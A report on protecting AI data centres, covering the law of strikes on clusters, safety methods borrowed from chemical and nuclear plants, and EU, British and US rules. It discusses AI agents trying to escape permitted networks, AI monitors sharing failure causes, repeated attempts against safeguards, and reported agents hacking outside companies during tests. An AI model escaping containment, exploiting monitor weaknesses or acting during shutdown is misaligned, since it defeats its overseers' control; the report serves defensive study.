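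The number of targets depends on the attacker's goal. Destroying most of a country's AI capacity would mean hitting hundreds of sites, as Mazarr says. Stopping one frontier training run might mean hitting one site, or a few if the company has linked several by fibre. All of these sites would be large enough for satellites to find. With present methods, dispersal makes a particular project harder to destroy but does not hide it. If training over ordinary internet connections ever reached frontier scale, the argument for deterrence by sabotage would be much weaker.

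The disagreement also depends on how fast AI advances. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, none of which would give a country absolute power. If he is right, rivals have little reason for a desperate strike, and making sites resilient is a cheap precaution. If a sudden leap is possible, a cluster that nobody can attack is much more frightening to everyone who doesn't control it. Since nobody knows which is true, a private owner has good reason to buy ordinary resilience measures, and a government should consider how rivals would react before it pays for a bunker.

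### When may a state attack a data centre?

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Many governments also accept self-defence against an imminent attack. Training a model is not an armed attack, so a missile strike on a rival's cluster to stop a training run would almost certainly be illegal under current law. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" and expect norms to change, but they concede that few people see it that way yet.

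Once a war has begun, the law of armed conflict applies. The two-part test that Mačák described comes from the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977. A data centre meets the test if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if attacking it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but most lawyers regard the test as binding on every state by custom. The American government reads it more broadly than most, to include some economic assets that sustain a war effort.

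A cluster that runs an army's targeting software would normally pass the test, but one that trains a commercial chatbot would not, even though an army might someday buy the chatbot. "Purpose" covers intended future use, so a signed contract to supply the finished model to the armed forces would make the chatbot case harder to decide.

If military work in a shared data centre meets the legal test for a military objective, the building can become one despite its civilian tenants. Attacking it is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. RUSI includes outages, lost data and effects on other essential services among the possible harms to civilians, but lawyers disagree about whether losing data or service counts without physical damage or injury.

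Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify their target, which is difficult with a cloud site. RUSI notes that large cloud companies do not publish who their clients are or where their clients' work runs, and that work can move between regions almost seamlessly. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the Amazon sites it struck held American or Israeli military work. If a military task has moved overnight, a strike on its old location harms civilians for no advantage. A company that lets military work move freely among four shared sites may give an enemy an argument for attacking all four.

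The protocol also requires defenders to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. For a military cluster, this favors a remote site, which Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend. A remote site puts fewer civilians at risk, which also makes a strike on it easier to justify. An operator with both military and civilian customers could put the military work in a separate building with its own power and cooling, so that an enemy could disable it without cutting off the civilian customers. However, a separate building is easier for the enemy to identify.

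## Which methods carry over from chemical plants, explosives stores and nuclear reactors?

Engineers have spent decades working out how to limit accidents at chemical plants, explosives stores and nuclear reactors. An AI company can use some of their methods unchanged, mainly for fuel, power and cooling. Most of the methods need changes to work for agents and model weights, and a few don't work for them at all.

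### Inherently safer design

In June 1974, a temporary pipe failed at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. Tens of tonnes of hot cyclohexane escaped and exploded, killing 28 people. The explosion inspired the engineer Trevor Kletz to give a lecture called "What You Don't Have Can't Leak", according to AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*. Kletz argued that designers should eliminate hazards where they can, instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to control them (AIChE, 2012).

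His 1984 paper described four strategies, which an industry body later put into simpler words, according to Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety*. The ammonia example below comes from NSPE, an American engineers' society.

| Strategy | In a chemical plant | On an AI site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold less | Smaller tanks of toxic gas | Fewer copies of the weights, fewer permissions per agent |
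| Substitute | A less toxic solvent | A small model with no hacking ability for routine maintenance |
| Moderate | Ammonia diluted to 19%, which doesn't boil off into a large cloud | Read-only access, or a cap on changes per minute |
| Simplify | Fewer valves to set wrongly | Fewer internal services with outside connections |

Moderation can be very effective for agents. The fleet of 10,000 agents described earlier made about 300 changes to outside systems during a five-minute shutdown. If every change had to pass through a gateway that allowed only ten a minute, the fleet could have made at most 50.

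A chemical plant that stores one tonne of chlorine instead of ten makes its worst possible leak a tenth as large. Keeping fewer copies of a model's weights gives a thief fewer places to look, but it doesn't reduce the loss from a successful theft, because each copy contains the whole model. To remove the hazard, a company has to delete every copy, which it can do with old checkpoints that nobody needs.

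The most reliable limits are physical. According to Control Global's *Exploit inherent safety first*, the water in a water-moderated reactor becomes less dense as it heats up, which weakens the chain reaction. No similar physical effect slows an agent fleet as it does more harm. The nearest equivalent is a limit built into hardware, such as the bandwidth cap around the enclave that holds the model weights.

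The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* notes that designers often cannot avoid a hazard, because the process needs it or the alternative costs too much. An AI developer has this problem with its best model, since the abilities that make it dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. Removing a hazard can also move the risk elsewhere. Smaller chemical tanks need more deliveries by road, and a company that deletes its spare checkpoints will lose more work in a fire.

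The evidence for inherent safety is mostly engineering logic and individual disasters, because nobody can count the accidents avoided by removing a tank. But the logic is strong, and it applies to attacks as well as accidents, since a saboteur can't release a chemical that the plant doesn't have.

### Inventory thresholds

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III, regulates sites by how much of each dangerous substance they hold. Most substances have a lower and an upper threshold, such as 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, or 2,500 and 25,000 tonnes for diesel and similar fuels. HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* explains the British version, in which crossing each threshold brings further duties. Inspectors must visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least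 every three years, according to Parltrack's *2010/0377(COD) Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*.

For substances of a similar hazard type, an operator divides the quantity of each on site by its threshold and adds up the results. The rules apply if the total is at least 1, so an operator can't escape them by storing several substances in amounts just below their thresholds. For example, a site with 1,500 tonnes of diesel (0.6 of the lower threshold) and 25 tonnes of stored natural gas (0.5) has a total of 1.1, which puts it in the lower tier.

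These rules can apply directly to a data centre's fuel. A 1,000 MW site would burn six million litres of diesel in a day, which weighs roughly 5,000 tonnes. In the EU, the site would reach the lower threshold by storing half a day's fuel and the upper one by storing about five days' worth.

A regulator could set similar thresholds for accelerators or agents, but a count of either is a poorer guide to danger than a weight of chlorine. A threshold for agents would need frequent revision, because the same number of agents may become much more capable overnight when their operator installs a new model, while chlorine stays as poisonous as it was. The EU's rule that an operator must count the largest quantity likely to be present at any one time would still be useful. Under it, a company that usually runs 5,000 agents but sometimes runs 50,000 would count as having 50,000.

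For model weights, a quantity threshold makes no sense, since a thief needs only one copy.

The European Union credits the previous Seveso directive with making major accidents less likely and less harmful, but its review found only that their rate "has remained stable". A stable rate could mean that the rules had no effect, or that they offset the risks of a growing industry.

The directive also calls for operators to exchange information when their sites are close enough for an accident at one to make an accident at another more likely or more severe. Two AI companies that share a substation should do the same. Agents can affect any company whose systems they can reach, so their operator needs emergency contacts at many companies besides its neighbors.

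### Explosives and distance

Armies decide how far apart to place explosives and people with a simple formula. The Department of Defense's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025) gives it as

D = K × W^(1/3)

where D is the distance in feet, W is the weight of explosive in pounds, and K depends on how much risk the department will accept. The cube root appears because a blast spreads through a volume, and doubling the radius of a sphere makes its volume eight times larger. Eight times the explosive therefore needs only twice the distance.

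| What needs protection | K | Distance for 1,000 lb | Distance for 8,000 lb | Expected pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another explosives store, no barricade | 11 | 110 ft | 220 ft | 8 psi |
| Public road | 24 | 240 ft | 480 ft | 2.3 psi |
| Inhabited building | 40 | 400 ft | 800 ft | 1.2 psi |

These distances account only for blast, and the department requires longer ones if flying fragments or heat would reach further. At the distance required for an inhabited building, the blast pressure is still more than eight times that of a 90 mph wind, and the department expects it to break 85% of small windows facing the explosion and all of the larger ones.

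The formula would help the owner of an AI site near a munitions plant. Spacing also works for the site's own fuel tanks and batteries, but those distances need to account for fire as well as blast. The 2025 edition of the regulation added provisions for lithium battery facilities.

The regulation's treatment of barriers is useful for agent fleets too. If four stacks of 2,000 pounds could all explode together, the department counts 8,000 pounds and requires 800 feet to an inhabited building. If tested barriers would stop one stack from setting off the next, it counts only 2,000 pounds, which needs about 500 feet. Partitions can limit the damage from a fleet in the same way, but before counting only the largest partition, the operator should have to show that a problem in one doesn't spread to the others. When stacks explode within milliseconds of each other, their blast waves merge, and the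 department treats them as one explosion. If a flaw reaches several partitions before staff can stop the first, the operator should likewise plan for damage from all of them together.

Distance does not protect against harm sent over a network, because a malicious command, unlike a blast, does not weaken as it travels. The Department of Defense faces a similar problem with rockets that might ignite in storage and fly off. It ignores their flight range when setting separation distances, because allowing for it would be impractical. An AI operator has to control the network connection instead of relying on distance.

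### Layers of protection

Chemical companies often estimate the chance of an accident with layers of protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst estimates how often something goes wrong, then multiplies that frequency by the chance that each protective layer fails to stop it. Britain's workplace safety regulator describes the result as a frequency to compare with a target (HSE, 2016).

Suppose agents try to leave their permitted network once every ten years. Two layers should stop them, a monitor that watches their actions and a filter that blocks their connections, and each fails once in every 100 attempts. If the layers fail independently, the agents get out

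0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year

or once in 100,000 years. But the two layers may share a cause of failure, such as a software library, a password or a tired engineer. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both, then

chance that both fail = (0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both layers fail separately. The result is about 11 times higher than it would be if the layers were independent.

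| Share of failures with a common cause | Agents get out once in | Compared with independent layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100,000 years | 1 × |
| 5% | 17,000 years | 6 × |
| 10% | 9,300 years | 11 × |
| 20% | 4,800 years | 21 × |
| 100% | 1,000 years | 100 × |

A third layer with the same common cause of failure would barely help, since the agents would still get out about once in 10,000 years. An independent layer, even a much less reliable one that failed one time in ten, would reduce that to about once in 93,000 years. An owner should therefore prefer a crude but separate safeguard, such as a physical limit on the cable, to another sophisticated one that runs on the same management plane.

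In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested that 11% to 20% of failures, depending on the equipment, have a shared cause, while an industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. For emergency shutdown valves and similar equipment, the suggested figure rose from 5% to 12%. Rates varied a lot between installations, so these averages may not fit any particular plant, let alone a data centre. The averages still show that experienced engineers with decades of records underestimated how often failures share a cause.

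Analysts can make the same mistake in a risk analysis. In 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed and caused a huge explosion after its gauge stuck and a separate high-level switch failed. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) later examined seven analyses from similar sites in detail. Most contained inappropriate or very uncertain data, and some treated events as independent when they may not have been. At one site, tank gauges and a separate alarm gave two warnings of an overfill, but both relied on people to carry out a manual shutdown. On an AI site, two monitors would have the same weakness if both sent their alarms to the same night-shift engineer.

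The estimate of how often something goes wrong matters as much as the layers. If agents tried to leave once a month instead of once a decade, the same two layers, sharing a tenth of their failures, would fail to stop them about once every 77 years.

### When the layers are AI models

Some companies will use one AI model to monitor another. Two copies of the same model share nearly everything, so the bottom row of the table may be about right for them. Two different models should do better, but probably not as well as the top row. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. The correlation was also higher among more accurate models, so a company that replaces both of its monitors with better ones may get fewer misses in total, but a larger share of those misses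 may be common to both monitors.

Models can also make the same error in ways that look different. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 34 partly correct programs for one problem failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures had the same root cause. On another problem, four models produced 209 of the 254 solutions that ran out of time, and the strongest models produced none, so the choice of model still matters.

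These studies tested models on questions and programming problems, so the results may not carry over to the monitoring of agents. An operator can measure how much its own monitors' failures overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts how often two models give the same wrong answer and compares the result with chance. The operator could similarly show two monitors the same 10,000 simulated attacks. If each missed 100 and they failed independently, they would miss about one attack in common. If they missed 11 in common, about a tenth of their failures would be shared.

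### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment extends this arithmetic to a whole plant. Analysts use an event tree to work forward from an initial failure, branching on whether each safeguard works, and a fault tree to work back from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study, published by the NRC in 1975, as the first large use of both to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex machine.

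The method works for a cluster's power and cooling much as it does for a reactor, because engineers have failure records for pumps and generators and know what happens when one stops. Suppose the grid fails once a year, the generators fail to start 2% of the time, and in a quarter of those cases the reserve of cold water runs out before anyone can fix them. The hall then overheats 1 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years.

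It works less well for AI models, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose model might fail. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the number of possible links between parts of a risk model grows quickly. Five uncertain quantities form ten pairs that might be related, and ten quantities form 45. Most current AI risk models assume none of the pairs are related, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

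*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) proposes a modified version of probabilistic risk assessment. Assessors search systematically for hazards, trace how each could lead to harm, and put the risk in a broad band instead of calculating a single figure. A band is less misleading than a precise figure with no data behind it, but two assessors could still choose different bands.

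The method's record in nuclear power is encouraging but hard to measure. The 1975 study drew attention to small leaks and operator errors, but the industry didn't act on it well enough, and in 1979 a stuck valve and confused operators led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Core meltdowns are too rare to show statistically whether the assessments prevented any.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. It hasn't had a platform disaster on that scale since, but companies also improved their valves, escape routes and work permits, so we can't credit safety cases alone.

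A safety case can also create false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, partly because the people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was already safe.

The method depends on the system staying as the case describes it. If a case takes three months to write and the software changes every week, about a dozen updates will have gone in before anyone can approve the case. An AI company could list the assumptions behind each claim and check them automatically. If an update gave agents a new network connection, for example, the case for their isolation would lapse until someone had reviewed it. Jackson and colleagues add that a safety case does not cover every risk or estimate how likely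 each one is, so it needs a risk assessment as part of its evidence.

### Independent shutdown systems

Reactors have a protection system that is separate from the controls operators use every day. Many of these systems use several detectors and shut the reactor down only if at least two detect an emergency. If each of three independent detectors misses a real emergency once in 100 times, two or more miss it only about three times in 10,000. Requiring two detections reduces false alarms by the same proportion. An AI operator could use three different monitors this way to avoid stopping its fleet on a false alarm. If each monitor also missed one emergency in 100, but a tenth of those misses had a common cause, two or more would miss an emergency about 12 times in 10,000.

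In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods fall in if the power fails. An agent fleet works on a similar principle if it loses permission to run when its control service fails. The operator has to protect this design from its own staff and agents, who will have an incentive to add exceptions to keep work going.

A reactor still needs cooling after its chain reaction stops, because its fuel at first gives off several per cent of its full-power heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then flooded most of their backup generators and electrical equipment, and three cores melted without cooling. Stopping an agent fleet is likewise only the first step, because agents can leave behind programs and passwords.

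### Near misses and peer review

Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling water. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Engineers' written warnings about the incident never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

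Near-miss reporting systems exist to pass on such warnings. The EU's accident-reporting system includes near misses of particular technical interest, and American pilots have reported theirs to a confidential scheme run by NASA since 1976. Flying has become far safer since then, but better engines, navigation and training all contributed. Davis-Besse shows what can happen when a warning isn't shared, which is good evidence for near-miss reporting but doesn't measure how much it helps.

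AI companies have useful near misses to report. OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged suspicious behaviour by its agents two weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, and other companies running similar tests could have learned from that alert. However, unlike a report about a leaking valve, a report about a gap in a network may help an attacker, so companies would need to send the details to a trusted group first and publish them after fixing the problem.

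American power companies responded to Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979. It sends teams that include experienced staff from other plants to inspect a site, and keeps their findings confidential so that people will speak openly. Its ratings can affect what a plant pays for insurance. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules over the same period, and owners had strong financial reasons to run their plants more smoothly, so it is unclear how much peer review contributed to the fall.

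Peer reviewers can miss things too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over years in which both government inspectors and industry reviewers had visited.

The system works partly because nuclear operators depend on one another's reputations, since governments may close every plant after one serious accident. It also helps that a company in Ohio rarely competes for customers with one in Georgia. AI companies share some of that interest in avoiding a disaster, but they compete directly and keep their methods secret, so few would let a rival's engineers inspect their clusters. Reviewers from an independent body could instead examine locks, networks and shutdown drills without seeing research.

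### How far the analogy holds

The largest difference between accidents and attacks is that attackers adapt. A valve that fails once in every 100 times it is needed fails more or less at random, but an attacker looks for conditions that make a safeguard fail, especially a single condition that disables several safeguards at once. The failure rates used in a layers of protection analysis are therefore far too low for attacks.

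Nuclear security engineers also face intelligent attackers who adapt. They rely on the design basis threats and mock attacks described earlier instead of estimating how often terrorists will strike. An AI company can do the same, so it need not reject nuclear methods altogether, but it should borrow from nuclear security when it plans for attacks and from nuclear safety when it plans for accidents.

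That answer is less convincing for attacks over a network. Armed intruders at a reactor probably get one attempt, and they risk their lives. A hacker or a misbehaving agent may be able to try repeatedly with almost no effort or risk. If a safeguard fails one time in 100 and each attempt is independent, somebody who can try 300 times has a 95% chance of getting past it. The operator therefore has to make each attempt harder and also limit the number of attempts, for example by stopping an agent after its first few blocked connections.

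Frequent software changes also weaken the comparison. Suppose a safeguard gets an update every week, and each update has a one in 1,000 chance of disabling it without anyone noticing. If staff test the safeguard every six months, a broken one stays broken for three months on average, so it is out of action about 1.3% of the time. That alone is worse than the one failure in 100 assumed earlier. Testing after every update would remove nearly all of this risk, and it's much easier with software than with a valve on an oil platform.

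Operators can also make up for some of the missing failure data by running many inexpensive tests. After 300 realistic tests without a failure, an operator can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. After 30,000 without a failure, it can be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. However, the tests measure only how the safeguard performs against attacks the testers thought of, and a new model may behave differently from the one tested.

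The hardest difference to deal with is the size of the worst case. A tank can't release more chlorine than it holds, but no physical law limits the harm from stolen weights or a runaway fleet, which depends on what the model can do and which systems it can reach. An operator can impose some limits from outside, such as a bank's ceiling on the payments an agent may make, but not on a copy of the model that somebody else controls.

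The table sorts the methods by how well they suit an AI site. Some methods appear more than once because they suit a site's fuel or cooling better than its agents.

| Method | Use on an AI site | Verdict | Main reason or change needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inherently safer design | Permissions, services and old checkpoints | Transfers | Anything removed needs no protection |
| Inventory thresholds | Fuel | Transfers | The existing rules can apply directly |
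| Distance | Explosions and fires | Transfers | The physics is the same |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Power and cooling | Transfers | The equipment has failure records |
| Inventory thresholds | Accelerators and agents | Transfers with changes | Revise them as models improve |
| Layers of protection | Agents and intruders | Transfers with changes | Measure shared failures and limit repeated attempts |
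| Probabilistic risk assessment | Agent behaviour | Transfers with changes | Use broad bands, and expect unlisted failures |
| Safety cases | Running a fleet | Transfers with changes | Review the argument when the software changes |
| Independent shutdown | Running a fleet | Transfers with changes | Plan for harm that continues after the stop |
| Near-miss reporting | Incidents and blocked attacks | Transfers with changes | Withhold details until companies have fixed the flaw |
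| Peer review | Site security and shutdown drills | Transfers with changes | Use reviewers who don't work for a competitor |
| Inventory thresholds | Model weights | Does not transfer | One stolen copy is enough |
| Distance | Harm sent over a network | Does not transfer | Commands don't weaken as they travel |

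## What do laws, standards and company policies now require?

No law in the European Union, Britain or the United States sets a detailed physical security standard specifically for AI clusters. Some of the rules that apply bind the company that develops a model, and others bind whoever runs the building. At a site like New Carlisle, where Anthropic uses chips that Amazon owns, the duties may be split between the two companies.

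### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for both the models and the machines behind them, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. These are models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale.

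The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so a site with 818,000 H100-equivalents, like New Carlisle, would pass the threshold in about eight and a half hours at 40% of its peak speed. The experts who led drafting of the EU's safety and security guidance assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years.

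The EU AI Act does not define "adequate". Recital 115, an explanatory passage in the Act, mentions "cyber and physical access controls" as possible measures against leaks, unauthorised access and theft. It does not mention fires, power failures or military attack.

### What the EU's code of practice adds

A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 gives more detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary, but a company can use it to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a formal standard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it.

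Each signatory must write a "Security Goal" that lists the attackers it intends to stop. The list must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The goal resembles the design basis threat that a government writes for nuclear plants, except that the company decides whether to include hostile states.

The code's main measure for buildings is to admit only people who need to be there and to search regularly for intruders and unauthorised devices. Signatories must also keep a register of every place that stores unreleased weights, encrypt stored copies and check the backgrounds of people with access. They should test their physical access controls with frequent mock attacks "as appropriate". The code does not specify how long barriers should delay an intruder or how quickly guards should arrive.

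The code treats models as possible insiders that might copy themselves to outside systems or sabotage work, and it lists isolated software environments as a defence. Few other rules address this risk as directly.

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, if it explains the change. It doesn't have to protect a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption makes sense as a rule about theft, but such a model may still run services that people depend on.

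Signatories describe their security in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report is normally due by the time they release the model, although the security measures apply from development onwards. A thief might therefore steal a late checkpoint months before the AI Office learns how the company was protecting it.

### How the Commission checks

In May 2026, the European Commission still needed companies' consent to examine their most advanced models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Since 2 August, it has been able to demand documents and access to models, require corrections and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In extreme cases, it can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

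The Commission first used these powers in late August, after agents had hacked outside companies during tests. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Most of the requests were about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*). She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

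The European Commission's requests to AI labs under the EU AI Act include safety questions about how companies protect physical infrastructure and how they would stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the requests are legally binding and that the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. Receiving a request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

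The AI Office may not have enough people to follow up on every answer. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that about 40 of its staff work in the AI safety unit. The Commission later added 38 people to the office as a whole, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. A study cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Few of the office's staff are likely to specialize in physical security.

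### Data centres as critical infrastructure

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires large and medium-sized companies that provide cloud or data centre services to protect their systems, and the physical environment around them, against all kinds of hazards. More detailed rules from 2024 cover power supplies, fire, flooding and perimeter control. The companies must also give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

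A cloud company that rents machines to an AI developer would normally have to comply with the EU's NIS2 directive. But the directive's definition of a data centre service excludes a company's own data centre if it serves only that company. A developer that trained models in its own building for its own use might therefore have no duties as a data centre provider. The EU has a separate directive on the physical resilience of critical organisations, but its main duties do not apply to digital infrastructure, because lawmakers expected NIS2 to cover it.

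Britain declared data centres to be critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gave operators more government support in an emergency but no new legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would add some. As introduced, it covers data centres with at least 1 MW of IT power, or 10 MW if they serve only their owner, so it would include every large AI cluster in Britain. The duties would bind operators only after the bill becomes law and ministers bring them into force.

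The United States does not list data centres as a separate critical infrastructure sector. They come mainly under information technology and communications, two of the 16 sectors the White House reaffirmed in April 2024. Making them a separate sector would mostly bring advice and shared intelligence, because the federal designation does not itself impose security standards. In June 2026 the American Security Project called for a new body to coordinate the federal agencies whose responsibilities overlap at data centres, including in emergencies.

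### State laws in America

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have heavier duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks that covers how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and unauthorised changes. The law does not require specific locks, guards or tests.

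The law does require a company to follow the plan it has published. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its promises, which makes the promises more credible. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

A California law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a company's best model and nobody had yet been hurt, the company would not have to report the theft under this law.

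New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar in scope but allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois also has a measure, SB 315. One plan can cover several of these regimes, and METR (2025) published a sample plan that marks which parts come from the EU's code and which from California's law.

### Defence contracts and the White House accord

The American defence budget law for 2026 may eventually lead to stricter requirements. Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it buys. The framework must cover insider threats, supply-chain tampering and theft, with the strongest protection for the most capable systems. It also covers companies that store or host AI for the department, so it could apply to data centre owners as well as developers. Companies will have to follow the framework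 only once the department writes it into contracts, and it would not bind operators of clusters that do no military work.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could check a site's doors and guards if the company's internal controls include them. Ignoring the accord would be embarrassing for a company but not illegal.

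| Instrument | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; withdrawal of a model |
| EU's NIS2 directive | National authorities, who can inspect sites | For the largest operators, a national maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| Britain's bill, once in force | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Up to £17 million or 4% of turnover |
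| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US defence rules, once in contracts | Defense Department | Loss of the contract, and penalties for false claims |
| White House accord | External auditor | Nothing in law |

A developer with $50 billion in yearly turnover could face an EU fine of $1.5 billion. California's maximum fine for one violation is about what 70 minutes of idle equipment costs at New Carlisle, so the publicity would probably worry a company more than the fine.

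### Why ordinary security standards fit badly

When a law requires only "adequate" or "appropriate" security, companies usually point to a recognised standard. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation published a comparison of the best-known standards with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. The standards included ISO 27001 and SOC 2, under which outside auditors examine a company's security, and SP 800-53, the American government's catalogue of security measures. The main finding was that none of the standards was designed for AI training.

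The foundation does not reject the standards, since much of their advice on passwords, access and record-keeping still applies. But they do not identify checkpoints or training runs as critical assets, so a company could pass an audit while protecting its checkpoints like ordinary backup files. Companies also lack common terms for incidents such as a poisoned training run, which makes their reports harder to compare. The standards rarely require protection against spying on a machine's radio emissions, except in places that handle classified material.

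The foundation suggests starting from the strictest set of measures in SP 800-53 and adding an "overlay", a document that adapts them to AI clusters. This would be faster than writing a new standard. The SL5 draft already builds on SP 800-53.

NIST has begun work on guidance on securing AI data centres. It published the first draft of its analysis, SP 800-239, on 27 July 2026 and invited comments until 25 September. In the draft, Guo and Tomlinson start from earlier guidance for scientific supercomputers and look for what is different about AI. They divide a data centre into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. They then list threats to the whole data centre by type, such as supply-chain tampering, insiders and firmware attacks.

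Some threats involve no attacker, such as a defective chip that produces wrong answers without an error message, which may damage a model much as tampering would. In its draft, NIST recommends screening hardware, repeating some calculations and requiring a person to approve critical steps such as putting a new model into service. It also calls agents "insiders" because they act on their own with access that outsiders lack.

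The draft covers only the computing environment. NIST leaves the perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, supply chains and staff to a separate project. Private companies can ignore the guidance, and the draft states that established standards for AI data centres are lacking. It is therefore a useful list of problems, but not yet a standard that a site can pass or fail.

### What the leading developers promise

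Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that ties stronger protection to what a model can do.

| Company and policy | What triggers stricter security | What the policy then requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, rules in force until February 2026 | A model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons | Protection mainly against sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state |
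| OpenAI, 2025 framework, "High" | A model that could make existing routes to severe harm easier | Strong enough security controls before release |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework, "Critical" | A model that could open up new routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has defined them |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | A model that gives serious help with weapons or cyberattacks | Roughly SL2 |
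| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | A model that greatly speeds up AI research | Roughly SL3 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | A model that can fully automate AI research | Roughly SL4 |

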